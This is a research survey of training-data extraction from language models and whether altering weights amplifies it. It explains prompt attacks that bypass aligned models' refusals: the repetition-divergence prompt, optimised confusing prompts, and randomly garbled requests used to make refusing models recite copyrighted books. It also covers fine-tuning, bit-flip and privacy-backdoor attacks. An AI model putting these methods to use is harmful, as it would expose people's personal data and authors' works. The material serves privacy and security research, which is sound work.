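# Whether tampering with a language model's weights can increase training-data extraction

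## Memorised text, extraction, and ways of altering weights

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, facts, and the way a legal letter tends to open. But it also memorises some passages and can reproduce them word for word, and these may include private details or copyrighted books. Researchers have mostly studied this leak from outside, by sending prompts to a finished model and checking its output. An adversary who can also alter the model's weights has more ways to try to extract text. How much more text this yields has to be measured by experiment, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as extraction.

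### Weights and next-token probabilities

Such an adversary alters the weights, also called parameters: the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets them through many small corrections. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, give the standard rule. The training program takes a batch of m examples, measures the model's error on them with a loss function L, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

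$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(x_j, y_j, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same kind of rule to an already trained model, using new examples.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score y(v), called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary V, and turns the scores into probabilities:

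$$P(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1}) = \frac{e^{y(z_t)/T}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{y(v)/T}}$$

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, set out the usual ways of picking a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability; a high temperature T flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. Top-k sampling does the same after discarding all but the k most probable tokens. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation starts again. If a passage z consists of an opening of a tokens (the prefix) and a continuation of j tokens (the suffix), the chance that the model continues the prefix with exactly that suffix is a product:

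$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} P(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1})$$

Researchers who have the weights can compute this number in one pass over the passage, without generating anything.

### Storing text and getting it out

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights contain a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where the model generates that text. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model can memorise text that no known prompt elicits. Weight tampering is worth studying because an adversary who alters a finished model may be able to extract such text, though not a passage that training never stored. Text from the adversary's own fine-tuning data does not count, since the adversary put it there.

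Several formal definitions are in use. In Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, a training sequence s of n tokens is (n,k)-memorised if prompting with its first k tokens makes greedy decoding produce the remaining n−k exactly:

$$\text{Greedy}(s_{1:k}) = s_{k+1:n}$$

If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the sequence passes the test. The result depends heavily on k, the number of tokens of context. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, prompted a model with 6 billion weights from the open GPT-Neo family, using a sample weighted towards text that occurs many times in its training data. They extracted 33% of the sequences with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450 tokens. The weights were the same throughout,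 so researchers who let prompt length vary in a tampering experiment can easily mistake its effect for an effect of the tampering.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of memorisation by whether the person writing the prompt has the training data. A suffix x is discoverably memorised if Gen(p) = x, where Gen is the model's generation routine and p is the true prefix of x in the training data. A training example x is extractably memorised if an adversary without access to the training data can construct some prompt p for which Gen(p) = x. Tests of discoverable memorisation suit an auditor who holds the data and wants something like an upper bound, while extractable memorisation is closer to what an outsider can steal. Early results for the two were very different. Tests of discoverable memorisation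 found about 1% of training data memorised, while the first extraction attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, recovered some 600 sequences.

### Fifty tokens, and a control

Any of these tests needs a minimum match length, usually 50 tokens. Nasr and colleagues chose that figure after comparing RedPajama, the largest training set in their study, with news articles that postdated it. Apart from direct quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded repetitive strings such as blank space and lists of numbers. Cooper puts 50 tokens at roughly 37 words, but the conversion depends on the text. Carlini and colleagues counted an average of only 25 words per 50 tokens in the GPT-Neo training set, which mixes prose with computer code.

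Shorter matches are weak evidence of memorisation because a competent model often produces common phrases, such as "at the end of the day", by chance. Coincidental matches quickly become rarer as the run gets longer, because each further word multiplies the possible wordings. The prompt can cause false positives too. If a chatbot repeats a sentence supplied in the prompt, that is not evidence that the sentence was in its training data. A detailed plot summary may also supply enough names and events for a model to rebuild a short run of the original. This is part of Cooper's criticism of the five-word matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of fine-tuned commercial models.

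Exact matching undercounts extraction because it misses near-verbatim copies that a reader would call extracted. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage whose exact continuation had a measured probability of zero, while versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 0.863.

A negative control estimates the rate of false positives. The researcher repeats the whole measurement on text that the model cannot have memorised, so any successes are spurious. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran two such controls in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. First, they tested Phi 4, which its developers did not train on whole copyrighted books, on a copyrighted book and found extractable text in only four small areas. These contained famous quotations,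 including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which very probably appeared elsewhere in the model's training data. They also tested Meta's Llama models on books from 2025, after the models' training data ended. For one of these books, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of 10⁻¹³%, which is about a trillionth of their 0.1% threshold for a success.

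The control also has to suit the text. When Carlini and colleagues gave their GPT-Neo prompts to a GPT-2 model trained on a different dataset, it still completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the 6% were number sequences and stock phrases. Fine-tuning a model on novels may simply make it better at guessing how novels go. The control text has to go through the tampered model, with the same prompts and the same matching rule, because a control on the original model alone would miss this effect.

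### Why a small change can matter

A 50-token suffix meets the 0.1% threshold only if its tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 87.1%. Near that level, small changes in per-token probability greatly change the probability of the whole suffix. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, it produces the suffix with probability 0.90⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 95% per token the figure is 7.7%, which is 15 times as high, and at 99% it is about 60%. Going from 90% to 95% takes a rise of only about 0.75 in the correct token's logit relative to the others. Clumsy tampering can also make extraction less likely, since lowering the per-token probability to 85% reduces the figure to 0.03%. These examples are simplified, because a change in the weights raises the probability of some tokens in a real passage and lowers that of others.

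A single wrong token can make greedy decoding fail to extract a memorised passage. Hayes and colleagues show a passage for which the open model Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions of the suffix, but second at the 37th. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and did not return to the true text, although every later token would have ranked first if the 37th had been correct. A change in the weights that only swapped the top two tokens at that position would have let greedy decoding extract the whole suffix.

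Amplification is the rise in extraction after tampering, with prompts and sampling held fixed. For one passage, with original weights θ and tampered weights θ′, it is the ratio

$$A_z = \frac{p_z(\theta')}{p_z(\theta)}$$

and for a collection of passages one compares the share extracted before and after. The ratio of 15 in the example looks dramatic, but an adversary with an untampered model can also just ask again. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. For even odds, the passage at 0.5% needs 135 attempts and the passage at 7.7% needs nine. Amplification of this size is worth roughly 15 times as many queries, which may cost less than the tampering. Tampering has a better case where the original probability is so low that no realistic number of attempts would help, or where an aligned model refuses the request every time.

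### Exposure and membership inference

Some privacy experiments measure signals weaker than extraction, and their results are easy to misread as recovered text. Exposure applies to canaries, invented secrets that researchers plant in training data. Let R be the set of all secrets the canary's format allows, and let the rank of a canary be its position when one sorts R from most to least probable under the model. Carlini and colleagues, who introduced the measure, define

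$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

"The Secret Sharer" describes a test in which the sentence "The random number is 281265017" was planted in a model's training data. The sentence ranked first in likelihood among a billion candidates, which gave it the maximum exposure of about 30. Yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from those words would not have produced the planted sentence.

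In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to recent models, using four-digit codes. The maximum score is then log₂ 10,000, or 13.29, and a code ranked hundredth scores 6.6. They report recovery separately for the reason just given. They also found that canaries that appeared only two or four times in the training data scored higher when other canaries appeared more often. A comparison between a tampered and an untampered model therefore needs the same set of canaries for both.

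Membership inference asks only whether a given text was in the training data. The person asking already has the text. In its simplest form the attack answers yes when the model's loss on the text falls below some cutoff τ:

$$-\log P_\theta(z) < \tau$$

With a lower τ, the attack raises fewer false alarms but misses more true members. The area under the curve of true positives against false positives (the AUC) summarises this trade-off, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Stronger attacks train many reference models, some with the text and some without, to learn what loss to expect in each case. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with up to a billion weights each. Under typical training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. They found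 no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a tampering method that improves membership inference may not improve extraction.

### Who alters the weights, and when

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attackers with query access, who can only send inputs, from attackers with model control, who can change parameters through a fine-tuning service, open weights or the updates they send in shared training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they come before, during or after fine-tuning. For leakage, it is more useful to sort them by whether they come before or after the model learns the data at risk. For instance, if someone sabotages a trained model and posts it on a download site, the attack comes after the model learned its original training text but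 before it learns the patient notes that a hospital later uses to fine-tune it.

An adversary who tampers with a model after it has learned the data tries to make text already held in the weights easier to extract. This puts people at risk if their writing or personal details were in the original training data. Open weights or a paid fine-tuning service gives the adversary enough access. An adversary on the same machine can also cause hardware faults with Rowhammer, a technique that flips stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells. *TFL* (2026), a bit-flip attack that plants false answers, assumes a shared machine and full knowledge of the weights, but no access to the training data. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) removes the need to know the weights.

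In federated learning, participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them. An adversary who takes part or runs the server can tamper with the shared model during training, which puts the other participants' data at risk.

An adversary can tamper with a pretrained model before the victim fine-tunes it. Feng and Tramèr (2024) show in *Privacy Backdoors* that tampered weights can let the attacker reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Another 2024 paper with the same main title uses poisoned models to strengthen membership inference. The adversary needs a way to get the model to the victim, such as a public model hub, and later some access to the fine-tuned model. These attacks target the data the victim adds during fine-tuning, not the original training data.

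Whatever the timing, random damage differs from targeted change. For a small change Δθ in the weights, calculus gives

$$\log p_z(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \log p_z(\theta) + \nabla_\theta \log p_z \cdot \Delta\theta$$

A random change to the weights typically affects a passage's probability √d times less than a change of the same size that follows the gradient, where d is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, √d is over 80,000. A random change is also as likely to lower the probability as to raise it. *TFL* therefore uses gradients to choose which bits to change, typically fewer than 50. Even targeted changes have to be large enough. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), successful poisoning required changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences that arise when a computation is repeated. An adversary seeking unknown text cannot compute the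 gradient for it, because that requires having the text, so the change has to target something related, such as the model's refusals or its tendency to continue a document.

It also matters who uses the altered model. Someone who downloads open weights and fine-tunes them has a private copy. That person can ruin the copy's other abilities without consequence and can prompt the original without limit, so unlimited prompting is the fair baseline. Fine-tuning through a company's service also produces a model separate from the one ordinary users get, as Cooper notes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) assumes a more invasive attacker, who has write access to a published model, perhaps through a stolen publishing account, and passes the altered version on to others but cannot see their queries or outputs. That version has to keep working normally or its users will drop it. The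 change can affect every prompt they send, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, points out that defences which inspect inputs will find nothing unusual in those prompts.

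## Extraction by prompting alone

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights still controls the prompt and the number of attempts. They can often influence how the model picks its next token, and they may have several versions of the model to choose from. Researchers have explored each of these options extensively, and their results are the baseline that weight tampering has to beat. Some of these attacks require no prior knowledge, while others require the exact words that come before the secret.

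### From GPT-2 to three regularities

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can memorise some passages exactly even when its average error is barely lower on training text than on new text (about 10% lower for GPT-2). At the time, many researchers expected large language models to leak very little, because this gap was small and developers trained the models on huge collections of text, often in a single pass.

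Their attack began by generating a large, varied set of texts from GPT-2 with three sampling methods. They then ranked the texts by six measures, most of which compare GPT-2's probability for a text with an estimate from a second model. This comparison helps separate memorised text, such as a postal address, which gets a high probability only from the model that memorised it, from bland, fluent sentences, which get one from both. Finally, they took 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations of sampling method and measure, searched for them online, and had GPT-2's creators check them against the training data. Over 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim copies of training text, including 67% of those from the best combination.

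This attacker needs only the model's outputs and probabilities, not any training text. The recovered text included one person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, and some passages had appeared in only one training document. But the attacker cannot choose whose details come out, and Nasr and colleagues later estimated that the attack had recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data.

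In 2022 Carlini and colleagues tested extraction as an auditor with the training data could, by prompting models with the true openings of training sequences. Within the GPT-Neo family, the share of sampled sequences they could extract grew in proportion to the logarithm of model size, of the number of times a sequence occurred in the training data, and of prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, or about 5.7 points per doubling. The fit was almost perfect (R² of 99.8%), though the family has only four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion weights. To measure the effect of duplication, they grouped sequences by how often each occurred, from twice to 900 times. Models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times, but the share was above zero even there and rose steadily with repetition. Longer prompts raised the share from 33% to 65% in the largest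 model.

Those percentages come from a sample weighted towards repeated text, so they are a poor estimate for a typical document. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

The person writing prompts controls only the last of the three quantities, prompt length, because the developer settles the model's size and the duplication in its data before anyone sends a query. A longer prompt also has to consist of the document's true text. An auditor or someone who has found most of a leaked file can supply 450 tokens of a document, but a stranger looking for secrets cannot.

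### How much a stranger can reach

The gap between the auditor's 1% and the stranger's 600 sequences might exist because prompts written without the training data rarely elicit memorised text, or because researchers failed to recognise much of the memorised text they elicited. To find out, Nasr and colleagues repeated the 2020 approach on nine models with public training data. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and replaced the manual web searches with an automatic search of the whole training set.

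The main problem was checking whether output came from the training data. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the generated tokens were part of a 50-token sequence copied from training text, and each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct sequences of this kind. Prompting the 6-billion-weight GPT-Neo model with the true prefix extracted 30.1% of a set of sequences, and random prompting extracted 14.5% of the same set. Random prompting recovered 35% of the sequences that the true prefixes had extracted, plus some that they had missed. It requires no knowledge of the training data, but it took several hundred billion tokens of output to get this result.

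The number of samples can change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, at first emitted new memorised text faster than the larger GPT-Neo model, but it then slowed down, and with enough sampling GPT-Neo had leaked more. A tampering experiment that takes too few samples from the original and altered models could therefore rank them wrongly.

### Aligned models and the divergence result

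Chat models are harder to attack this way because they answer messages instead of continuing text such as a snippet of Wikipedia. Their developers have usually also trained them to decline some requests for memorised material. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their random prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model they tested, only 0.02% of the 50 million generated tokens belonged to a copied passage. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable model that continues text. This suggested that alignment had cut leakage by a factor of about 40.

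They then found a kind of prompt that made the model repeat itself at length. After a while the model stopped following the instruction and "diverged", producing text that resembled ordinary web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small part was copied from the training data, and the model emitted memorised text about 150 times as often as it did by default. With $200 of queries, they collected over 10,000 distinct verbatim examples, the longest of which had more than 4,000 characters. The examples included personal details of dozens of people. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes this as the first large-scale extraction from an aligned model inside a production system.

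The attacker needed a paid account but no knowledge of the training data. Proving that the output was training data was harder, requiring a search of nine terabytes of public web text and three weeks of computing on one large machine. As far as Nasr and colleagues could tell, the prompt worked only on this model. They told OpenAI about it and waited 90 days before publishing.

The factor of 150 compares the diverging chat model with the same model responding normally. The diverging model emitted training data only about three times as often as the base model, which lacks the chat training. So most of the gain came from undoing the effect of alignment, and the memorised text was already in the weights. If a tampering method removes a model's refusals and yields a hundredfold gain over ordinary requests, it may have achieved no more than this prompt did. To show that changing the weights works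 better than prompting, the experimenter also has to run the best available prompt attack on the original model.

### Uncertainty before recitation

Nasr and colleagues found divergence by trial and error, and it is unreliable. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 repetition prompts to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model stopped repeating in 78% of cases, but then mostly produced meaningless text. When memorised text did appear, it came after a run of unusually uncertain predictions.

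They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token:

$$H_t = -\sum_{u \in V} p_{t,u}\,\log_2 p_{t,u}$$

Here p with subscripts t and u is the probability of token u at position t. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and about 6.6 bits when it spreads the probability evenly over a hundred tokens. With prompts made of random tokens, the five tokens before a memorised passage had an average entropy of 6.64 bits, compared with 6.10 bits in outputs without a memorised passage. With a fine-tuned model and Wikipedia snippets as prompts, the figures were 7.21 and 3.81 bits.

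The first of these gaps is small. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the lower figure in each pair comes from the first five tokens of an output, while a memorised passage can begin anywhere. Ko and colleagues argue that high entropy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of recitation. The averages support a link between the two, but they are fairly weak evidence that high entropy is necessary.

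A confusion-inducing attack builds on this link. It searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model's entropy, averaged over every position in the string, as high as possible. The search replaces tokens step by step, using the model's gradients to find promising replacements. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the weights, but doesn't change them and needs no training text.

With optimised prompts, 22.2% of 500 outputs from Llama 2 70B contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of text found in public training collections. Earlier prompt attacks on the same model scored between 0.2% (repetition) and 8.6% (snippets from Wikipedia). The most informative comparison is with random tokens, which scored 10.8% without any search, so the optimisation roughly doubled the rate. The attack reached 16.0% on the older Llama 1 65B and 6.0% on OLMo 7B, a smaller open model.

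These rates count outputs, whereas the ChatGPT rates count tokens, so the two are not comparable. A popular passage can also count several times. Much of the recovered text is familiar material, such as film summaries, sports history and boilerplate from software download sites.

The attack was less effective on aligned models. On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, the optimised prompts scored 1.2%, no better than random tokens. After Ko and colleagues briefly fine-tuned that model on questions paired with the wrong answers, the same attack scored 3.0%. This 2.5-fold increase is a direct measurement of amplification, but it rests on about 15 outputs against 6. Fine-tuning on ordinary data instead lowered the verbatim rate to 0.7%, so not every change to the weights increases extraction.

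The paper's largest contrast is on Llama 3-Instruct 70B, where the combined attack scored 18.8% and an earlier fine-tuning attack by Nasr and colleagues scored 2.8%, both allowing up to ten wrong tokens in 50. Both attacks alter the weights, so comparing them does not measure what prompting alone can do. Prompting the unaltered model with random tokens scored 1.2% by the same standard. Combining fine-tuning with optimised prompts evidently extracts much more from this model, but these figures do not separate their contributions.

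### Whole books

A test that stops after 50 tokens cannot show whether a model will reproduce a long work. Cooper and colleagues measured extraction probabilities for passages from Books3, a pirated collection of books, in 13 open-weight models, and found that substantial parts of some books were extractable. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step in that work, in which Llama 3.1 70B was given a short piece of the true text and generated the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. The experiment used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations instead of committing to one token at a time, and it produced the same result on every run. An attacker needs the opening of the book and a copy of the model to repeat this, because commercial services do not offer beam search.

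Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, through services that showed them text but no probabilities. In the first phase, they supplied the opening sentence or two of a book, with the end cut off, and asked for an exact continuation. They went on to the second phase only if a single unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the missing part. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used an automated search that randomly garbled the request until the model complied. In the second phase, they repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any more of the book, until the model refused, reached an ending or used up the budget.

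To score the output they looked for long stretches that match the book in the right order. Their program joins matching runs separated by a word or two and throws away anything under 20 words. It then joins runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards whatever is still under 100. If m is the number of matched words left and |B| the length of the book, the share recovered is

$$\text{nv-recall} = \frac{m}{|B|}$$

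A hundred words is far above the usual 50-token minimum, and the score excludes passages that come out in the wrong order, so it probably undercounts the extracted text. The results for the first Harry Potter novel are below, with costs for the second phase only.

| Model | Share recovered | Garbled requests before one worked | Requests to continue | Cost | Longest matching stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
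| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. These are the best cases. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' runs recovered 10% or less, even though they mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. They also tuned the settings separately for each service and warn against using the results to rank the companies.

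The negative control was a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training of all four models had ended. Every model failed the first phase on this novel, but every model also failed it on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that is in Books3, so failing that phase does not show that a book was absent from the training data. Because the control never reached the second phase, it did not test the scoring of long outputs. That scoring relies on the 100-word minimum to prevent false matches, which seems ample for verbatim prose.

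GPT-4.1's run ended when the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its score of 4.0% partly reflects that refusal rather than how much the model has memorised. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they started afresh with the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. An adversary who could remove the refusals by changing the weights might extract much more, but some of that gain is already available to anyone who has the first sentence of each chapter and keeps retrying.

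This attacker only needs to know how the book begins, but checking the result requires the whole book. Cooper and colleagues wrote of their own, much cheaper extraction that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". The method suits an author or a court that wants to establish what a model contains. It is of little use for extracting a private letter whose opening the attacker has never seen.

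### Decoding for partly memorised text

Where one wrong token makes greedy decoding lose a memorised passage, an attacker who sees the model's probabilities can try to pick the right token without touching the weights. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, first counted how often this might matter. For a suffix of n tokens, let ŝ be the token the model ranks first at each position, given the true text up to that point, and s the true token. Then

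$$k = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{s}_t \neq s_t]$$

is the number of corrections that greedy decoding would need. They computed k for the last ten tokens of 7,000 training sequences, using Pythia 6.9B. On average 10.5% of the sequences needed no correction, 8.2% needed one and 10.6% needed two. Computer code did worst, with over 40% needing none.

Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of sequences as partly memorised, which is too generous. A competent model will correctly predict several of ten tokens in a text it has never seen, so a sequence with four or five errors may not be memorised at all. Sequences with only one or two errors are stronger evidence of memorisation, although a ten-token suffix is short enough that some of these could be lucky guesses too.

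Their method, membership decoding, borrows the idea behind the GPT-2 ranking and applies it to every token. A small reference model h estimates how predictable each candidate token v is in general, and the attacker picks the candidate with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{2P_f(v)}{(1+\alpha)P_h(v) + (1-\alpha)}$$

P_f is the target model's probability, and Chen and Shokri set α to 0.5. Suppose the target gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and the true token 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. Greedy decoding chooses the common word. Membership decoding chooses the true token, which scores about 1.39 against 0.71 for the common word. The constant in the denominator matters a good deal. Setting α to 1 removes it and makes the score a plain ratio, so a very rare token can score highest just because the reference model gives it almost no probability. In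 the tests, that version recovered practically nothing.

The gains were small. On Pythia 6.9B, the method recovered 9.1% of the sequences that needed one correction and 0.2% of those that needed two. With 50-token suffixes on the 2.8-billion-weight version, the figures were 6.0% and 0.5%. The method also kept only 87% of the sequences that needed no correction, which greedy decoding gets right. On these averages, replacing greedy decoding with the method would lose more passages than it gained. Using it as a second try would add fewer than one passage per hundred.

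Membership decoding requires the true prefix (over 100 tokens in most of the tests), the target's probabilities for its top 20 tokens, and a reference model that splits text into the same tokens. The reference model can be very small. One with 70 million weights worked for targets with up to 12 billion. Sampling can also extract the text that membership decoding recovers with one correction. Ten random samples per prompt, or a narrow beam search, did about as well as membership decoding but used more computation.

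### Combining prompts, sizes and checkpoints

Most measurements of extraction use one model and one prompt format. An actual attacker can try many and keep whatever works. More, Ganesh and Farnadi, in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, count a passage as extracted if any model in a set G, given any modified version of the prompt from a set F, continues it correctly:

$$\text{CDM}(p \,\|\, x) = \max_{\text{Gen}_i \in G,\; F_j \in F} \mathbf{1}[\text{Gen}_i(F_j(p)) = x]$$

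They tested this on 100,000 sequences from the training data of the Pythia models, which come in several sizes, with copies called checkpoints saved at successive stages of training. They used only checkpoints saved after the model had seen the test sequences.

Combining setups extracts more than the strongest one alone, because weaker setups extract some passages that stronger ones miss. More and colleagues call this partial overlap churn. Some passages came out with a short prompt and not with a long one, and Pythia 6.9B yielded a substantial number that the 12B model did not. Even adding random characters in front of the prompt, which lowers the overall success rate, brought out some new passages. Combining checkpoints made the largest difference, raising the extraction rate by more than half compared with a single checkpoint. Varying two of prompt length, model size and checkpoint together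 gave two to three times the rate of the standard setup, and varying all three raised it further, with diminishing returns. The pattern persisted, at lower rates, in models whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

In a separate test, More and colleagues cut 2,000 training passages off just before a piece of personal information. The best single setup produced the right information for 22% of them, the five model sizes together for 31%, and the combined checkpoints for 33%. They also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computation among attacks, with the computation for each attack rising in proportion to model size and with the square of prompt length. Several attacks on smaller models, each needing little computation, often recovered more than a single attack on the most vulnerable setup did. They found the best mix by searching all the combinations for the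 highest yield, but an attacker would have to guess it in advance.

The main limit on these results is that they depend on advance knowledge. The attacker already has the true text that precedes the secret, and the experimenter checks the answers against the known secret. An attacker who asks five models for a phone number may get five different numbers. The experiment counts this as a success if one of them is right, but the attacker still has to find out which one.

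Churn also complicates any test of weight tampering, because a tampered model is effectively another checkpoint. It will probably yield some passages that the original did not, and lose others, even if the tampering did not make memorised text easier to extract. A list of newly extracted passages is therefore weak evidence on its own that tampering increases extraction. The experimenter also has to count the lost passages and give the original model as many varied attempts as the two models had combined.

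## Where memorised text sits in the weights, and what damage does to it

An adversary who holds the weights could look for memorised text in them instead of prompting for it. If a memorised passage were stored in a known set of weights, enlarging those weights might make the model more likely to output it. Researchers have worked a lot on locating memorised text, nearly always to delete it, and very little on strengthening it. Their deletion experiments are also relevant to a cruder attack, in which the adversary alters weights without knowing where the text is stored.

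The models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, write the output of that network as a sum over its neurons:

$$o = \sum_i h_i\, v_i$$

Here h_i is the activation of neuron i, which depends on the input, and v_i is a fixed column of weights. Zeroing or doubling an activation everywhere has the same effect as zeroing or doubling its column, so experiments that change activations also show what an edit to the weights would do.

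### Finding the text

Gradient attribution starts from a passage the model can reproduce. It computes how much the loss on that passage would change if each weight moved slightly, and treats the most sensitive weights as candidates for where the passage is stored. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, did this for a batch of 50 paragraphs from the 442 that the smallest GPT-Neo model continues exactly for 50 tokens. To avoid picking weights that matter for all text, they used an objective that raises the loss on one memorised paragraph while holding predictions on other paragraphs steady. They then trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. This removed the paragraphs at least as well as training every weight and did less harm to other text, while training a random 0.1% did not work.

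Ablation tests importance by taking parts away. The simplest version removes one neuron at a time and records the rise in loss ℓ on the passage z:

$$A(i) = \ell_{\theta \setminus i}(z) - \ell_\theta(z)$$

Neurons work in groups, so these single scores are rather poor predictors of what happens when many neurons are removed. Chang and colleagues compared five methods, and the best was Hard Concrete, which learns an on-off switch for every neuron at once to find a small set that still reproduces the passage. When they removed the top 0.5% of neurons in nearly every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the model lost 57.7% of the target passage's tokens and 14.7% of the tokens in other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses.

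Both methods need the passage in advance, which an adversary seeking unknown text does not have. The third approach, which uses the curvature of the loss, mostly avoids this requirement. Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values in a given direction. Earlier work had found that curvature is high around individual memorised examples. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that directions used for single memories nevertheless rank near the bottom when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction with curvature 100, and that this direction is flat for the other 999. Its average curvature is only 0.1, whereas a direction that serves grammar, with curvature 1 for every passage, averages 1.

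Computing all the curvatures of a large model is impossible in practice, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For one weight matrix W, let a be the inputs to it and g the gradients at its output. The curvature is then roughly

$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[g g^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[a a^\top]$$

Let the first factor have eigenvectors u with eigenvalues λ, and the second have eigenvectors v with eigenvalues μ. Each pair (i, j) gives one component of the matrix, with size C and curvature Π:

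$$C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j, \qquad \Pi_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

The edit keeps just enough of the highest-curvature pairs to account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. It requires about 20 million tokens of ordinary text and no list of memorised passages, although Merullo and colleagues used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

### What removal costs

In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, editing three of the 32 layers while keeping 60% of the curvature reduced exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Exact recitation of a separate set of famous quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

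The edit left logical reasoning at 95% to 106% of its original level, but reduced recall of facts without a source text to between 74% and 86%, and arithmetic to between 66% and 74%. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic and rare facts evidently share components with memorised text, so an adversary who enlarged those components would also disturb arithmetic and the recall of rare facts.

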